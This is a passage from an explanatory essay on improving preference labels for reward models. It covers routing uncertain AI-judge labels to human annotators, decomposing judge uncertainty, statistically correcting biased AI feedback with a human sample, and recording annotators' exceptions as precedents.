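|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| 6–7% human labels, on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| 6–7% human labels, on routed pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The routed labels did slightly better than a full set of human labels, perhaps because the final reward model smoothed out some of the annotators' noise. But 89.6% is far above the rate at which annotators usually agree, so the human labels in this experiment were probably more consistent than those most developers collect.

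A more serious weakness is that this router finds labels that don't fit the pattern, so it can miss a consistent bias that has become part of the pattern, such as always preferring the wrong answer when a user is taking another medicine. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a set of 100,000. If 2% of the confident labels shared the same error, the sample would contain about two of them.

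The method also reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model's scores, without further review. Most of these labels are probably mistakes. But if the AI judge usually favors stating the dose and correctly makes an exception for one user, that label may also conflict strongly with the scores. The router could then reverse the judge's correct label in a broken-leg case.

A router can also use the judge's confidence. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), comparisons go to a stronger model when a cheap AI judge has low confidence. The researchers set the confidence threshold to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. That guarantee covers all the comparisons the system decides, taken together, so the system could still be wrong about most questions of one rare kind.

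A judge's stated confidence is a poor guide. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a recent OpenAI model to predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and below 1 when the description mentioned only that the die was weighted. Its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

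Lail's main point is that a judge can be uncertain for two reasons, and more labels help with only one of them. It may predict a 60–40 split because people really are divided, or because it doesn't know what they think. Lail separates these with the formula:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + the judge's ignorance of their views

To estimate ignorance, Lail treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels, then adds the labels the developer already has. Suppose two comparisons both have an estimated split of 60–40, but the first estimate rests only on the AI judge while the second also uses ten human labels. The total uncertainty is the same for both, but one more human label would reveal more about the first.

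Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each classified by 100 people. Collecting labels for the 10% of pairs with the most estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than collecting them for the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. However, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels would have worked about as well.

This way of choosing questions suits annotators who provide evidence about people's views. If annotators have the authority to decide, the developer should also send them questions on which it already knows they disagree, because their role is to decide those questions.

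### Using a human sample to correct AI labels

A developer can also leave the AI labels unchanged and correct for their average error during training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this with a large set of AI labels and a small sample of comparisons labeled by both people and the AI judge.

In a simplified example, the judge picks the answer that states the dose in 90% of 10,000 comparisons. In a separate sample of 500, the judge picks that answer 88% of the time, while people pick it 60% of the time. The judge overstates the preference by 28 points in that sample, so the developer lowers the 90% to 62%.

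Xia and colleagues apply the same subtraction to the loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits its labels and that training reduces:

corrected loss = loss on the AI-labeled set − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The average covers only the human sample. If a model fits the AI labels in that sample better than the human labels, the difference in brackets is negative, and subtracting it increases the loss. This reduces the benefit of copying the judge's mistakes.

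The weight w matters when the answers in the two sets come from different models. For each answer in a pair, the researchers divide its probability under the model that wrote the AI-labeled set by its probability under the model that wrote the human sample. They multiply the two ratios to get w, so a pair whose answers are typical of the AI-labeled set counts for more in the correction.

The AI labels add more when the judge agrees with people more often. In the example, the corrected figure of 62% has a standard error of at least two percentage points, hardly better than the 2.2 points from the 500 human labels alone. If the judge and the people disagreed on only 5% of pairs, the standard error would be about one point. The sample may also be too small for rare questions. If 1% of comparisons involve other medicines, only about five of the 500 human labels will cover them.

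In most of their tests, Xia and colleagues imitated a bad AI judge by reversing 40% of the labels at random. They then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs, which served as the human sample. Another test used a small AI model's labels instead of the random reversals, and a larger model's labels instead of human labels. The table shows the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

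| Test | All labels treated alike | With the correction | Every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Conversations | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversations, with a small AI model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction clearly helped, but random reversals produce noise, and developers need the method mainly for consistent bias. With the small model's more realistic mistakes, the correction closed about 60% of the gap between treating all labels alike and having every label correct, compared with 92% in the other conversation test. The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the human sample, so it does not show how much the AI labels contributed.

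Xia and colleagues assume that the human labels are the right target, so they count any average difference between the AI judge and the human labelers as the AI judge's bias. If Angelova and colleagues had made the same assumption about bail, they would have counted every human judge's override as an improvement on the algorithm.

The target also depends on which people the developer includes. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Correcting the model toward the full group would have trained it on different values than correcting it toward the consistent annotators.

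### Turning exceptions into precedents

Neither routing nor statistical correction records why people disagreed with the AI judge. If the reason is recorded, the developer can test it. Suppose several annotators reject the answer that states the dose and write that the user is already taking a medicine with the same ingredient. The developer can write pairs of questions that differ only in that fact and show them to other people. If that fact changes their choices too, the developer can add the exception to the judge's instruction so that the default covers the next such case.

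The Sentencing Commission deleted most of its listed grounds for departing from its guidelines in 2025. However, an AI developer has more reason to keep such a list, because an exception that occurs once in 10,000 comparisons will occur about ten times in a dataset of 100,000.

Some exceptions are easier to recognize than to define. Courts handle these by comparing each new case with earlier decisions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a similar procedure for preference labels. For each new pair of answers, the system finds similar pairs that people have already labeled and includes them in the AI judge's prompt. Several strong models then judge the pair repeatedly, and the system combines their verdicts into one label. After each round, the researchers check the results against a separate set of human labels.

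*Case Repositories* (2023) proposes building such a collection deliberately. Experts would identify the features that matter in a field such as medicine or law, a language model would generate cases that vary those features, and members of the public would judge them. Developers could use the results as precedents alongside written principles. Such cases could show a judge that a question about a painkiller should get one answer when a pharmacist's assistant asks it and another when a parent dosing a small child does.

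Precedents can also spread mistakes. If one annotator wrongly makes an exception, an AI judge given that label as an example may repeat the error in every similar comparison. Without a recorded reason, the judge has to infer which similarity matters. It might treat a cautious label about two medicines with the same ingredient as a reason for caution about medicines in general.

A second annotator could review each departure before it becomes a precedent. The collection also needs ordinary cases in which people upheld the default, because an AI judge that sees only exceptions may start to treat them as normal.
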